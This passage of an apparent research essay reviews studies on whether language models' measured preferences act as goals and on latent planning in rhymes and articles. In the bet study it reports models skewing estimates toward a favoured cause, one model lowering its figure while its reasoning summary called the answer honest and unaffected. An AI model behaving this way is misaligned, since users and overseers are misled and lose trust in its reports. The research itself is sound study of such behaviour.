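Neither Dennett nor his critics would count a ranking as a preference if it appeared only in questionnaires. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether measured preferences motivate models. They fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that it had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

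| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first | Model and task pairs with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The judges could tell that the models wrote better when a prompt asked them to. Promising a model its favourite outcome made no detectable difference. These results support attributing a preference order to the models but count against treating that order as a set of goals, at least for tasks like these. This matches Wellman and Doyle's theoretical distinction between finding something desirable and being committed to pursuing it.

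However, when winning would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work over work from a prompt with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. So the promised consequences had some influence, but a cruder one than the detailed rankings would suggest.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a much stronger effect when the model's answer decided the outcome. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, landed there about 90 per cent of the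 time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest and unaffected by the bet. A model's statements about its own aims are therefore poor evidence of those aims.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Comparing a good cause with a bad one resembles Zhou and Ackerman's use of a harmful sponsor more than their fine-grained rankings, and choosing a number is easier than writing a better essay. In an exploratory experiment, however, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so values may sometimes affect models' effort as well as their answers.

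The bet comes close to a test of intention in the causal sense. A complete test would also need a version in which the user gives to the good cause regardless of the estimate. If the bias disappeared in that version, the donation would have been the reason for the bias. If it persisted, the mention of a threshold might be distorting the estimates in some other way.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) used dedicated questions to measure models' concern for themselves, for others and for the environment. It then had them play three social dilemmas, games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Models that were not told to adopt a persona showed the same gap between answers and actions, favouring their own payoff more than their answers had predicted. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another, especially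 when the model fitted to those choices also allowed for imperfect decision-making. Watching a model act is therefore probably a better way to predict its behaviour than asking it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers study planning by examining a model's internal representations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that a representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. When Lindsey's team suppressed that representation, the model usually ended the second line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words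 before it to fit.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Finding information about a future word in the model's internal state is not enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

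In the simplest test, models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to produce "accountant" should first produce "an". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did so reliably, while the two smallest always produced "a". Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely. This is a small case of means-end reasoning, in which the model chooses "an" because of the noun it is going to produce next.

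Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did, so the models had selected a sound without producing words that built toward it.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. In one test, they took couplets the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the second line again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it. They could also change the rhyme by altering the model's state at the end of the first line, often at that line's rhyming word.

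An alteration at the first line's rhyming word does not show whether a model plans its rhymes, however, because a model that wrote the second line without a plan and looked back for the rhyme only at the end would also go wrong. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared that position with the line break after it. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions, and five small components accounted for most of the effect. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, it did almost nothing. Those models had the information at the line break but apparently still looked back to the rhyming word.

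The same caution applies to preferences. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal states, and took this as evidence that the model represents those utilities. To show that the model uses those states when it chooses, researchers would have to change them and see whether its choices change, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes.

A planned rhyme meets some of Pollack's requirements for a plan, since a representation of the goal shapes the steps towards it. The plan lasts for about eight tokens, and these experiments do not test how firmly the model keeps to it. An experimenter could test this by inserting a few words halfway through the line about the rabbit to make "rabbit" awkward. If the model found another way to reach "rabbit", it would be showing something like commitment, whereas switching to "habit" would show that it had only predicted where the line was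 going.
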